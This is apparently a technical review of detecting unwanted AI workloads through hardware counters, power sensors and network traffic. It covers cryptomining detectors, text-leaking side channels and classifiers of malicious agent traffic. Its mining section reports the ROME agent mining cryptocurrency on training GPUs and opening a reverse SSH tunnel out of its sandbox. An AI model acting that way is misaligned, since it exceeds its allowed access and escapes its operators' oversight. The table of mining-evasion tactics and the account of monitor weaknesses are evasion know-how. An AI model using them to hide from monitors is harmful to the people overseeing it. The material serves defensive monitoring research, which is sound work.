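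An AI agent's commands run on a CPU, whose event counters might well detect the agent hammering memory or exploiting a browser. But an agent that has been given a password can copy a whole customer database without doing either.

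## Cryptocurrency mining, including mining by an AI agent

Cryptocurrency mining should be one of the easiest unwanted activities to detect from hardware. Many cryptocurrencies pay whoever first solves a mathematical puzzle that can be solved only by guessing. The mining program adds a number to a list of recent transactions and puts the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into an unpredictable string of digits. If the digits don't meet the currency's target, the program changes the number and tries again. A gaming GPU can do this more than 30 million times a second, and a miner's average income is proportional to the number of tries.

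A miner therefore has to do a great deal of computation to earn much, and that computation hardly changes from one second to the next. Most malware's computation is neither heavy nor steady. Cryptojackers mine on other people's hardware without permission, keeping the coins while the victims pay for the electricity.

### Mining on the main processor

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) looked for mining in the event counts of a computer's main processor. Each currency's puzzle uses the processor differently. Bitcoin's, for instance, needs mostly calculation, while Monero's needs mostly memory. They recorded 28 kinds of event, ten times a second for 30 seconds, on two laptops. They made 50 recordings of each of 11 currencies and each of 11 other demanding tasks, such as video encoding, a Skype call and a computer game. They summarised each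 recording in 336 statistics and trained a random forest on them.

The forest distinguished mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five seconds of data worked nearly as well as 30. The forest still scored high when it used only the least informative 40% of the statistics, so an evader would probably gain little by masking a few events.

The main test was easy, because the training and test data contained recordings of the same 22 programs. In a harder test, the forest was trained on one Bitcoin mining program and tested on another, and overall accuracy stayed above 99%. Bitcoin was only one of the 22 tasks, but missing it completely would have lowered accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, so the forest must have recognised nearly all of the Bitcoin mining. Different mining programs for the same currency have to perform the same calculation.

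Gangwal and colleagues did not test a currency whose puzzle was missing from the training data. They argue that a new currency's puzzle has to be public before anyone can profit from mining the currency, which gives defenders time to record the puzzle's signature. Defenders would also have to record it on every type of processor, because signatures from one processor did not work on another.

### The rhythm of a mining GPU

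According to *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024), Pott and colleagues showed that event counts from the main processor can detect mining on that processor with 96% accuracy but are not sufficient to detect mining on a GPU. They instead trained classifiers on the GPU's power, temperature, fan speed and utilisation.

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) detects GPU mining with a magnetic sensor that costs about $3 and sits on the outside of the computer's case. A mining GPU can draw up to 30 amps, and the magnetic field around its power cables changes with the current. Malware on the computer cannot alter the readings because the sensor is a separate device.

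The signal comes from the way a GPU divides up the work. In Ethash, a common puzzle for GPUs, each hash consists of a short calculation, 64 reads from random places in memory and another short calculation. The GPU hands a batch of hashes to its processing units and hands out the next batch when they have room. Each handover produces a peak in the current. Since the batches are all alike, the peaks come at a steady rate:

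mining frequency = hashes per second ÷ hashes per batch

The GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming GPU, has 28 processing units that each hold about 800 hashes, so a batch contains about 22,400. At 33 million hashes a second, it should produce 33,000,000 ÷ 22,400 ≈ 1,473 peaks a second. Across 14 GPU models, frequencies predicted this way differed from the measured ones by 4.5% on average.

This rhythm is more than a thousand times faster than the cycle of a large training run. Xiao and colleagues also found that the peak disappeared when they removed either the calculation or the memory reads from Ethash. They conclude that other repetitive programs are unlikely to produce the same signal unless they combine calculation and memory reads in the same way.

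The detector classified one-second recordings. On average, it caught 98.6% of mining and had a false-positive rate of 0.31%, which stayed below 0.7% on every GPU. The 80 non-mining tasks included 13 kinds of neural network training. Thirty-six of the 80 kept the GPU more than 99% busy, so utilisation alone could not have distinguished them from mining.

A false-positive rate of 0.31% still means about 270 false alarms a day on a GPU that never mines. Waiting for repeated alarms before acting would do little harm, because cryptojackers need to mine for hours to earn anything.

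As in Gangwal and colleagues' main test, the same programs appeared in the training and test data. The detector also caught more than 98% of mining with five other programs and, separately, with six other currencies. When the researchers trained it on one GPU model and tested it on the other 13, its average detection rate fell to 83.3%, and on one model it was only 49%. An owner could avoid this problem by training the detector on the GPUs it will monitor. All 14 models were consumer cards, so the detector's performance on data-centre GPUs is unknown.

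A GPU's own counters are too slow to follow this rhythm. Xiao and colleagues report that the built-in power sensor usually takes about 100 readings a second, far below the thousands needed. In preliminary experiments, they got a clearer signal from the power cables than from the magnetic field, but they decided against measuring the cables because it would have meant cutting them. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe clamps around a cable without cutting it and is easily fast enough, so a verifier who had installed one to detect training could probably use it to look for mining too.

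### An agent that mined during its own training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how an AI agent started mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The agent, ROME, was learning to do programming tasks by reinforcement learning. It worked in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain its mistakes and restrict its network access.

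Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the company's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, suspecting misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder on the servers. An intruder was plausible because intruders do probe networks and mine cryptocurrency on stolen GPUs.

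But the violations kept returning at irregular times, across several training runs. The team compared the firewall's alert times with system telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The team found in the logs that the agent had issued the commands itself.

ROME mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to its training. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a computer outside Alibaba Cloud. Firewalls usually restrict incoming connections more than outgoing ones. A reverse tunnel avoids the tighter restrictions because the connection is opened from the inside, and the outside computer can then send commands back through it. No task prompt included instructions to mine or open a tunnel, and the tasks required neither.

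The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning, but doesn't explain how mining could have improved ROME's score. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes mining as a way to achieve a high score, which goes further than the team's evidence. The team also doesn't establish whether something the agent read while working, such as a file in a code repository, prompted the mining.

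Afterwards, the team searched its logs for unsafe behaviour and sorted it into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of human rules, and behaviour that was deceptive or hard to audit. It then created training data by pairing tasks that contain hidden hazards with examples of safe solutions. In one such task, a programming job, changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut. Live Science reports that the team also tightened ROME's restrictions, but the team's own account of the incident mentions only the new training data.

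The firewall alert came from network traffic, not from power or utilisation data. The team does not say how long ROME mined, in how many episodes, how much computing it used or whether it earned anything. Nor does the team say whether the logs showed mining that the firewall had missed. The incident therefore shows that a network monitor can catch an agent mining, but not how often it would.

It is also unclear whether a GPU monitor would have detected the mining. ROME's training system could switch GPUs between generating attempts at tasks and updating the weights, and some GPUs could be partly idle while the slowest attempts finished. With such a variable workload, a rise in utilisation would probably have looked normal. A sensor that looked for the repeating pattern of mining might have done better.

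### Permission to mine

The team found out whether ROME or an intruder was responsible from its logs of the agent's commands, which a hardware monitor does not record. Even a perfect mining detector could not have distinguished between them, because a GPU calculates a hash the same way whoever starts the program.

Such a detector also cannot detect whether the mining is allowed. Xiao and colleagues mined on their own GPUs for about five hours to collect data, and their detector correctly labeled this as mining, but a cryptojacker's program would have produced the same signal.

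In June 2026, CNCERT, a Chinese cybersecurity agency, warned that malicious "skills" (add-ons for AI systems) could trick users into running mining software (Chang, 2026, *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*).

ROME's mining may not legally count as cryptojacking. TechRound, relaying a Forbes article, points out that cryptojacking laws prohibit the unauthorised use of computers, whereas ROME ran on Alibaba's own machines. The researchers still call the mining unauthorised, because nobody had assigned the GPUs to that purpose.

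Whether mining is a problem depends on what the machine is supposed to be doing, so a monitor needs that information. Any mining on a cluster reserved for AI training is a reason to investigate, but the same signal is normal on a server rented to a mining company.

Kimpson's declared-work monitor for a single GPU makes this comparison more generally, by flagging anything unlike the permitted work it has recorded. A mining detector requires much less information, because its owner only has to know that mining is not permitted on that machine and does not need recordings of all permitted work. It should therefore raise fewer false alarms than Kimpson's method when a legitimate training program is unfamiliar.

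This works because mining looks so different from AI training. If ROME had used the same GPUs to run inference with another language model for its own purposes, knowing what the cluster was for would not have made the signal suspicious, because the machines already spent much of their time on inference.

### Mining slowly to stay hidden

Gangwal and colleagues expect evasion to cost a miner money, because slowing the program or adding other work reduces the number of hashes. They assume that the attacker wants to mine as fast as possible. Xiao and colleagues tested several kinds of evasion on the GTX 1080 Ti:

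| General kind of evasion | Mining speed remaining | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the program file | Not reported | Above 98% |
| Disrupting the timing of the GPU's work | Not reported | 99–100% |
| Pausing for less than 77% of the time | More than 23% | Above 81% |
| Sharing the GPU with moderately demanding work | More than 21% | Above 96.5% on average |
| Sharing the GPU with very demanding work | Less than 21% | Below 50% |
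| Mixing different mining workloads | About half for each | 70.6% |

Disguising the file does not change the calculation. The methods that slow mining reduce detection only when they also remove most of the income. The method in the last row is an exception because two mining workloads at half speed may together produce about as many hashes as one at full speed, and so lose little income. It needs more GPU memory, however, which Xiao and colleagues think limits how far an attacker could extend it.

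These rates also apply to single one-second recordings, so a miner that escapes half of them could still trigger an alarm within seconds.

Xiao and colleagues consider mining unprofitable if it pauses for more than 77% of the time. That would often be true for someone who pays for the hardware and electricity, but a cryptojacker pays for neither. Even slow mining can be worthwhile if it lasts longer or runs on more machines:

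total yield = yield per hour at full speed × fraction of full speed × hours before discovery × number of machines

If a miner runs at full speed and the owner notices after two days, it earns two days' worth of coins. If it runs at half speed and the owner takes three weeks to notice, it earns as much as it would in 10.5 days at full speed. An attacker who wants the most money may therefore prefer to mine below full speed.

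Akamai, an internet security company, recently discovered a miner that worked this way. The company caught it on a honeypot, a decoy system that in this case appeared to offer access to a language model. The program used no more than 50% of the main processor's capacity, to avoid attention, and was disguised as part of the operating system. It also sent its mining traffic through a peer-to-peer network, so that blocking known mining connections would not stop it. A firewall that relied on recognising ordinary mining traffic, as Alibaba's may have done, might have missed it.

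Limiting processor use to 50% may hide mining from an owner who only notices when a computer becomes slow, but a detector that looks for the pattern of the calculation might still detect it. Gangwal and colleagues did not test miners with such a limit, but the magnetic sensor detected most GPU mining that paused for more than half the time.

Better detectors can reduce the damage from mining even if they miss some miners. If a detector reliably catches mining above a fifth of full speed, an attacker who wants to stay hidden can use at most a fifth of each machine's capacity. The attacker must then break into five times as many machines to earn the same amount as at full speed, and each extra break-in adds to the risk of being caught.

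This reasoning assumes that the miner wants money. No evidence shows that ROME was trying to maximise its income, and the team does not report any attempt to disguise the mining traffic. An agent that mined as a side effect of its training might run at full speed and be easy to notice, but an agent with a reason to hide could behave more like the program on Akamai's honeypot.

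## Topics and text inferred without reading the content

A monitor can recognise cryptocurrency mining because every miner repeats the same calculation. Inference is harder to classify because a model does much the same computation to write a recipe as to plan a break-in. To tell these requests apart without reading them, a monitor would need a side channel that varies with the text. Security researchers have found several, which their papers describe as attacks because strangers could use them to spy on users. A verifier using one to detect harmful requests would have to carry out the same attack on every user.

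### Topics from packet sizes

Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. Anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's wifi, can record the size of each packet and the time since the last one.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this is enough to recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 questions about it and put each question 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and kept 20 of the 100 money laundering questions for testing.

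The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the packet sizes and timings: a set of decision trees, a neural network designed for sequences, and a small language model adapted to take packet measurements instead of words. They scored each classifier by AUPRC, which is roughly its average precision over all detection rates. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this mix of questions.

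The best classifier scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models and at least 97% on 17. (McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 exceeded 98%, but their results table contradicts this.) Scores ranged from 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100% for Mistral Large. Packet sizes were more useful than timing, and classifiers using timing alone never scored above 85.4%.

### When the topic is rare

Almost half the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering. To estimate how well the method would work on real traffic, McDonald and Bar Or recalculated its precision assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, precision was 100% when the detector only had to catch 5%, 10% or 20% of the money laundering conversations. For eight of these models, it was still 100% when the detector had to catch 50%.

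These perfect scores are based on fewer cases than the ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations per target suggests. The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total, so 100% precision means that the classifier flagged none of those. A single false alarm among them would mean 10,000 ÷ 2,343 ≈ 4.3 false alarms for every target conversation. Precision at a 50% detection rate would then drop to about 10%, which is the result for four of the models. The test is too small to distinguish a detector that never raises a false alarm from one that raises one in every 3,000 unrelated conversations, and at this ratio most of the second detector's alarms would be false. McDonald and Bar Or also recommend a conservative reading.

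The unrelated questions, on topics like rainbows, coding courses and cell division, were also easy to tell apart from the targets. Questions about tax law or the legality of other crimes would have been a harder test, because their answers would probably resemble those about money laundering in length and style.

Even a perfect detector of questions about money laundering would not detect harm, because none of the 100 questions asks for help with laundering money. Most ask whether it is illegal, as a bank clerk, a law student or a novelist might.

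### How providers closed the leak

McDonald and Bar Or tested three countermeasures, mainly on GPT-4o mini, which was very vulnerable and unusually hard to protect:

| Countermeasure | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding filler of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake packets double or triple the traffic. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested.

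McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes, while some other companies had declined or not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft added random filler, which the researchers think probably removes the practical risk from current methods. The results on the 28 models all predate the fixes. A verifier relying on packet sizes would therefore have lost much of the signal within months, even though nobody was trying to evade a monitor.

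### Text from a model's internal choices

Hardware activity can reveal more than the topic of a text. In a conventional language model, every token passes through the same weights, so the work hardly depends on the text. Many newer models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 24 such layers and uses 4 of the 32 experts in each layer per token. Using only a few experts saves computation, but it also makes the hardware's activity depend on the text.

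The router's choice of experts can depend on meaning, though this was not obvious at first. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reported no clear link between a text's topic and the experts chosen, apart from a slight difference for mathematics. In a different model, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that 86% of the experts chosen for the word "bank" changed between river and finance contexts.

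An observer can recover text even if no expert specialises in a topic, as long as different tokens produce different combinations of experts. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts out of 32, so the choices in one layer can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits of information, and the choices in 24 layers can carry up to 24 × 15.1 ≈ 363 bits. Identifying one token in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. The information from different layers overlaps a good deal, so the actual total is far below 363 bits, but that limit is more than 20 times what is needed.

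In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b used for 100 million tokens of web text, then trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from those selections. The decoder got 63.1% of tokens right when it processed each one separately, and 91.2% right on new text when it processed 32 tokens together and could use their context.

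The decoder worked from a complete and correct record of the choices in all 24 layers, not from hardware measurements. Adding random errors to the record reduced how much text it recovered, but it still recovered some. It was not tested on a different model, and the best results are for passages of only 32 tokens.

In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) took hardware measurements by running DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses 6 of 64 experts per layer, on a single workstation while a second program monitored the processor or the GPU. While the model processes a prompt, the machine groups the tokens by expert, so an observer can find out how many tokens each expert received but not which ones. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, so the observer can work out which experts were used for each token.

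The counts alone were enough to identify a keyword when the prompt followed a fixed template. Ding and colleagues used invented health records covering 116 illnesses and identified the illness in these prompts 99.8% of the time. With free-form prompts, accuracy was 56.5% for short ones and 68.8% for long ones, even when they used the true counts instead of measured ones. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

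They also recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's answers when it ran on the CPU, and 82.5% when it ran on the GPU. Many of the wrong words were close in meaning to the right ones, such as "home mouse" for "house mouse". In another answer, 1999 became 1989, which leaves the topic clear but could matter a great deal to an investigator.

Accuracy depends heavily on the model's design. It fell to 9.5% on the short free-form prompts with a small model that had only four experts per layer.

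### Text from a processor's cache

Some attacks also work on models without a mixture of experts. A language model stores a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary and looks up that row whenever it processes the token. When a model runs on a personal computer, the main processor usually does the lookup and briefly keeps the row in its cache. Another program on the same computer can work out which rows are in the cache from how quickly they load.

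Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used this to reconstruct conversations with five models. They trained other language models to clean up the noisy measurements. Compared character by character, the reconstructed answers were on average 94.8% the same as the originals, and the reconstructed prompts 82.7%.

Prompts were harder to recover because the computer processes many of their tokens at once, so the measurements do not show the order. For prompts of around 200 tokens, the match fell to about a third. The recovered text usually kept the overall meaning, since the right words suggest a topic even when they are out of order. But word order can determine whether a request is harmful. A monitor might recover "owner", "server", "password" and "permission" without finding out whether the owner gave or refused permission.

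One result suggests that laboratory figures are optimistic. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (September 2026) monitored a different lookup, the one that turns the model's output back into readable text. In controlled tests with one model, another language model judged that 61.55% of the reconstructed openings had the same meaning as the originals. The share fell to 30.12% when they attacked the same model inside OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own computers. They attribute the drop to irregular timing and imperfect alignment of the measurements.

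### What the observer needs

None of these methods works from a distance on an unknown system. The table shows what each one required:

| Study | Position of the observer | Knowledge of the model | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Bar Or | On the user's network path | Access to the same service | Thousands of recorded conversations per model |
| Ding and colleagues | A program on the same machine | A copy of the model | About an hour to identify illnesses, 54–193 hours to recover answers |
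| Gao and colleagues | A program on the same machine | The layout of the model's file | None on the target machine |
| Weiss and colleagues | A program on the same processor core | The software that converts tokens to text | Minutes to hours of questions to the running model |
| Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty* | Control of the host computer | The model's weights | None on the user's prompts |

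Calibration means recording measurements for known text so that the observer can later interpret measurements of unknown text. A calibration doesn't always work under new conditions. When Ding and colleagues calibrated on medical answers and then tried to reconstruct answers to general prompts, the share of correct tokens fell from 93.6% to 67.8%. Weiss and colleagues have to recalibrate whenever the model's software restarts, because restarting changes how the computer arranges its memory.

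Jo and colleagues studied the setting closest to a real verifier's, a confidential virtual machine that a cloud company can rent out but is not supposed to be able to look inside. The model in it saved time by skipping neurons (its smallest calculating units) that would contribute nothing to the result, and which neurons it skipped depended on the text. Someone who controlled the host could recover nearly all of the prompt and the answer by monitoring memory access for just 100 neurons, which slowed the model by 3.7–7.2%.

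The observer needed the original model's weights but not those of a customised version. Jo and colleagues customised the models with LoRA and hid those changes from the observer, but monitoring 200 neurons still allowed nearly complete recovery for four of the five models. The attack would fail if the whole model ran on a GPU, where most large models run.

In each of the hardware experiments, the observer sought one user's text. Jo and colleagues assume that each user has a separate virtual machine, and the cache attacks target a model running on the user's own computer. Commercial services usually work quite differently.

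### One request among a billion tokens

Suppose a server produces a billion tokens a day (an assumed figure) and one harmful request accounts for 2,000 of them. Its share of the day's output is

2,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.000002

or two millionths. No power meter could find this in a daily total, and a harmless request of the same length would add about as much.

A monitor that measures shorter periods has a better chance of detecting the harmful request. A billion tokens a day is about 11,600 a second. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, the server is answering about 230 requests at once. The harmful request then lasts 40 seconds and makes up about one part in 230 of the output during that time.

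A harmful request is a small share of the work if the server computes it together with many others. Suppose one layer of a model uses 4 of 32 experts per token. With a single user, four experts are busy and 28 are idle, so an observer can see the router's choice directly. With 230 users, the router makes 920 choices at each step, and each expert receives about 29 tokens on average. If the choices were random, each expert's count would typically vary by about 5 from step to step, while the harmful request adds only 1 to four of the counts.

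Watching the whole request helps less than it might seem, because the other 229 users' topics also last for whole answers, and the background shifts whenever one user's answer ends and another's begins.

Ding and colleagues measured a mild form of this problem. Their accuracy at identifying which experts the GPU used fell from 94.3% to 68.4% when four other copies of the model were running on the same machine. Their second GPU method measures only how many tokens each expert receives. They expect other programs not to disturb it, because it uses Nsight, which labels each piece of work with the program that requested it. But in a commercial service, one program typically computes many users' requests together, so these labels would not separate the users. None of the hardware studies recovered text from such a server.

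Sharing a server gives much less protection on the network. Each user normally has a separate encrypted connection, even when the server processes many requests at once, so McDonald and Bar Or could classify conversations with busy commercial services. An agent exposes more than a chatbot does, because its commands also cause traffic that may reveal its task.

Mixing requests also gives less protection when they all belong to the same operator. If a criminal group rented a server and used it only to write fraudulent messages, mixing the requests would hide individual words but not necessarily the common topic. However, the group would also control the model, so it could alter the routing, one of the defences Nuriyev and Kulp list. The verifier's calibration might then be useless.

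### Detecting harm and protecting users

A monitor that can detect a request for malware can also reveal a good deal about innocent requests. Rahman and Tajdari's nine GPU counters, by contrast, reveal nothing about the text, so they pose little risk to customers' privacy but cannot show that a request is harmful.

Using more revealing signals is easiest to justify when the verifier has no other access. A company that serves its own model already has its users' prompts, so it does not need side channels. But a cloud company may not be allowed to see what its customers do on rented GPUs, and a government is unlikely to see what happens in a rival's data centre. Many people would accept some loss of privacy to detect the development of a biological weapon.

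The verifier could also limit that loss by using a sealed device that classifies the measurements on the spot, deletes them and reports only the alarms. The device could miss most conversations on a forbidden topic and still flag someone who held many of them. If each conversation had an independent 20% chance of being caught, someone who held 20 would trigger at least one alarm with a probability of 1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 99%. False alarms would be less harmful if an alarm led to an inspection instead of an accusation.

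Privacy advocates can reply that such a device would be dangerous in the wrong hands. McDonald and Bar Or worry about governments that punish people for discussing certain subjects. Changing the target from money laundering to political dissent would take only a new set of example questions. Stored measurements could also become more revealing over time. Nuriyev and Kulp raised the share of recovered tokens from 63.1% to 91.2% by improving the decoder, without any extra information about each token from the hardware. They recommend protecting records of the router's choices as carefully as the text itself.

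If both sides trusted the sealed device with measurements that are nearly as revealing as text, they could simply let it read the text, which would be more accurate. Side channels might still help check the operator, who could give the device harmless text while the GPUs processed something else. Measurements of the hardware might expose the mismatch. The verifier would only have to compare them with known text, which is probably easier than reconstructing unknown text. If a server processed hundreds of requests together, the operator would have to supply the text of all of them.

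Making the signal coarser does not reliably protect privacy while keeping detection useful. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens in each packet, and the best classifiers still scored 81.9% and 83.5% on them, so an observer could learn something about what users were discussing. But with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target conversation, the projected precision was at most 0.4%, which means at least 249 of every 250 alarms would be false.

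How much information hardware leaks will also depend on decisions unrelated to monitoring. Mixtures of experts and neuron skipping save computation by doing only the work that a particular text requires, and Jo and colleagues warn that any such saving can expose the text. They report that skipping neurons can make a model up to twice as fast, so a company that turns this off to protect its users loses that speed.

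## Malicious agent tasks identified from network traffic

Besides exchanging text with a model, an AI agent searches the web, installs software and connects to other machines. Each of these actions produces traffic with its own sizes and timing, which encryption does not hide, so an observer might recognise an attack without decrypting the traffic.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded the network traffic of agents doing harmless and malicious tasks, then measured how well existing methods could tell the two apart from traffic alone. The work is aimed at network administrators who want to know what the agents in their organisation are doing without inspecting users' data.

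### What the agents did

The experiment used coding agents, which run on the user's computer and call a language model on a remote server. It tested five combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with three models, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Qwen Code with Qwen3.6-Plus. Each run (an episode) had its own virtual network, so traffic from different tasks could not mix. One program saved every packet that entered or left the network, and the agent's log recorded when the agent called the model or ran a command.

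Of the 3,114 episodes, 2,698 were harmless. They came from 17 tasks in existing benchmarks, such as fixing a bug, answering a factual question, checking a scientific claim or booking a train. The other 416 came from three malicious tasks:

- writing code for attack techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how intruders operate
- trying to break out of a sandbox that restricts what Python code can do
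- attacking OWASP Juice Shop, an online shop with deliberate security flaws

Li and colleagues left out episodes in which the agent did nothing but refuse.

### Malicious or not

Li and colleagues compared 13 established methods of analysing encrypted traffic. Five classify individual connections and combine the results into a verdict on the episode. The other eight come from research on identifying which website someone is visiting, and treat the whole episode as one sequence of packets. The methods could use packet headers, directions, sizes and timing, but the researchers hid the IP addresses so that no method could succeed by learning which servers a task had used. The test set contained 209 episodes, 20 of them malicious.

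| Method | What it classifies | Accuracy | Mistakes in 209 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tik-Tok | Whole episode | 98.1% | 4 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Whole episode | 97.6% | 5 |
| ARES | Whole episode | 97.1% | 6 |
| TMWF | Whole episode | 96.2% | 8 |
| BAPM | Whole episode | 95.7% | 9 |
| NetCLR | Whole episode | 95.2% | 10 |
| Var-CNN | Whole episode | 94.3% | 12 |
| TFusion, TrafficFormer | Connections | 93.3% each | 14 each |
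| YaTC, NetMamba | Connections | 92.8% each | 15 each |
| FlowLens | Connections | 92.3% | 16 |
| AWF | Whole episode | 90.4% | 20 |
| Calling every episode harmless | – | 90.4% | 20 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of detection here. AWF, in the last row, caught 3 of the 20 malicious episodes and wrongly flagged 3 harmless ones, so it had the same accuracy as a program that never raises an alarm. Seven of the 13 methods missed more than half of the malicious episodes.

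The best methods did much better. Deep Fingerprinting caught 17 of the 20 malicious episodes (85%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless ones (1.1%). It used only the order of outgoing and incoming packets, up to the first 5,000. Tik-Tok also used timing and made one fewer mistake, too small a difference to show that timing helps. With so few test cases, Deep Fingerprinting's true detection rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%, and its false-positive rate from 0.1% to 3.8%.

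The five methods that classify connections raised no false alarms but caught only four to six malicious episodes each. All of them except FlowLens caught nearly every attack on the online shop and no episodes from the other two malicious tasks. This makes sense because an attack on a website sends scans and odd requests across the network. Writing malicious code and writing ordinary code both consist largely of calls to a model, and they differ in the text of those calls, which is encrypted.

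Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM did fairly well on all three malicious tasks, so even the less visible tasks must have left some trace over a whole episode. Li and colleagues point to repeated attempts to get around restrictions, extra calls to the model and changes of strategy. If they are right, an agent that succeeded on the first attempt would be harder to detect than one that struggled.

### What the detectors may have learned

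The malicious episodes also differed from the harmless ones in ways that have nothing to do with malice. These averages follow from the totals that Li and colleagues give for each scenario:

| Scenario | Episodes | Steps per episode | Connections per episode | Traffic per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and analysing code | 516 | 17 | 40 | 65 MB |
| General knowledge questions | 1,014 | 9 | 88 | 16 MB |
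| Assessing scientific evidence | 853 | 6 | 50 | 10 MB |
| Operating applications | 315 | 24 | 219 | 47 MB |
| Cybersecurity misuse | 416 | 23 | 132 | 74 MB |

The average malicious episode had about twice as many steps as the average harmless one and almost three times as much traffic. Length cannot fully explain how a detector tells them apart, since harmless episodes of operating an application took just as many steps as malicious ones. But length could help it separate misuse from ordinary programming, which opened less than a third as many connections as misuse did. Li and colleagues report no comparison between episodes of similar length.

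Another difference is that the attacks on the shop went to an isolated copy under the researchers' control, while the research tasks used real websites, which usually take longer to reply. Hiding the IP addresses does not hide that delay, although some harmless tasks also used local services, which reduces the problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled environments may have changed the timing.

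Leaving out refusals could have introduced another bias. If some models refuse malicious requests more often than others, the remaining malicious episodes come disproportionately from the more compliant models. A detector could then score well partly by recognising which agent was running.

Li and colleagues used a fairly lenient split between training and test data, dividing episodes at random within each task so that all 20 tasks appeared in both sets. The 3,114 episodes cover only 659 assignments, an average of nearly five attempts at each, and Li and colleagues do not say whether they kept all attempts at one assignment in the same set. The test set may therefore include attacks that another agent carried out in the training data.

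The paper reports no test on a scenario, task or agent that was absent from the training data, so it is unknown whether a detector trained on these three malicious tasks would notice an agent stealing customer records. It also reports no test on an agent that tries to make its traffic look harmless.

The harmless tasks in the collection include ordinary programming, which resembles writing malicious code, but no authorised security testing. The attacks on the shop were themselves authorised, because the researchers attacked their own copy of a program made for practice. The label "malicious" depends on the techniques the agent used, not on whether anyone had agreed to them. The 85% therefore measures how well traffic separates hacking from ordinary office work. That could be useful to a company where no agent should be hacking, but much less useful to a security firm.

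### Scenarios and single steps

The second task was to identify which of the five scenarios an episode belonged to. Accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 72.7%, and always choosing the most common scenario would have given 34.4%. The best method was NetMamba, which had missed 15 of the 20 malicious episodes in the first task. The methods often confused general knowledge questions with scientific ones, since both involve searching, reading and writing an answer.

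Li and colleagues also used this task to test which traffic matters. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points when they retrained eight of the methods on only the agent's calls to its model, and fell by 4.3 points when they used everything except those calls. Monitoring only the link to the model's servers would miss a scan of somebody else's network, but it might still reveal roughly what kind of work an agent is doing. They report this comparison only for scenarios, so it is unclear how much the model calls alone would reveal about whether a task is malicious.

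The third task concerned individual steps. A language model wrote a short description of each step from the agents' logs, and the researchers sorted the 3,295 different descriptions into 47 groups, such as searching the web, reading a file or attempting SQL injection (hiding database commands in text sent to a website). In one attack on the shop, the agent explored the site, listed its interfaces and then tried SQL injection. A monitor that recognised this sequence could give an investigator much better evidence than a single verdict on the whole episode.

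Existing methods are far from that. The eight methods tested put 35.5% to 46.2% of steps in the right group, while labeling every step a search would have been right 25.1% of the time. If errors were independent, a monitor using the best method would get three steps in a row right only about 10% of the time. The monitor would also have a harder task than the methods in this test, where the agent's log showed where each step began. The steps that matter most for security are rare in the test data, which contain 50 attempts at SQL injection, ten attempts to use credentials and five in the group for general exploits.

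### Which agent and which model

Traffic is much better at revealing what software is running. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 customised versions of ChatGPT, each built for a purpose such as drawing diagrams or finding research papers. These agents use their tools on OpenAI's servers, so an eavesdropper near the user sees only the traffic to and from the user's browser.

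The AgentPrint system divides each conversation into 1,800 equal slices of time and counts the packets and bytes going in each direction during each slice. A neural network then looks for patterns in the resulting 7,200 numbers. An agent that generates an image, for instance, first sends some text, then pauses, then causes a large burst of data. AgentPrint achieved a macro-F1 of 0.866 for identifying the agent and 0.924 for distinguishing five kinds of agent behaviour. When users could also be talking to agents outside the 50 in the study, the median score for identifying an agent stayed above 0.80.

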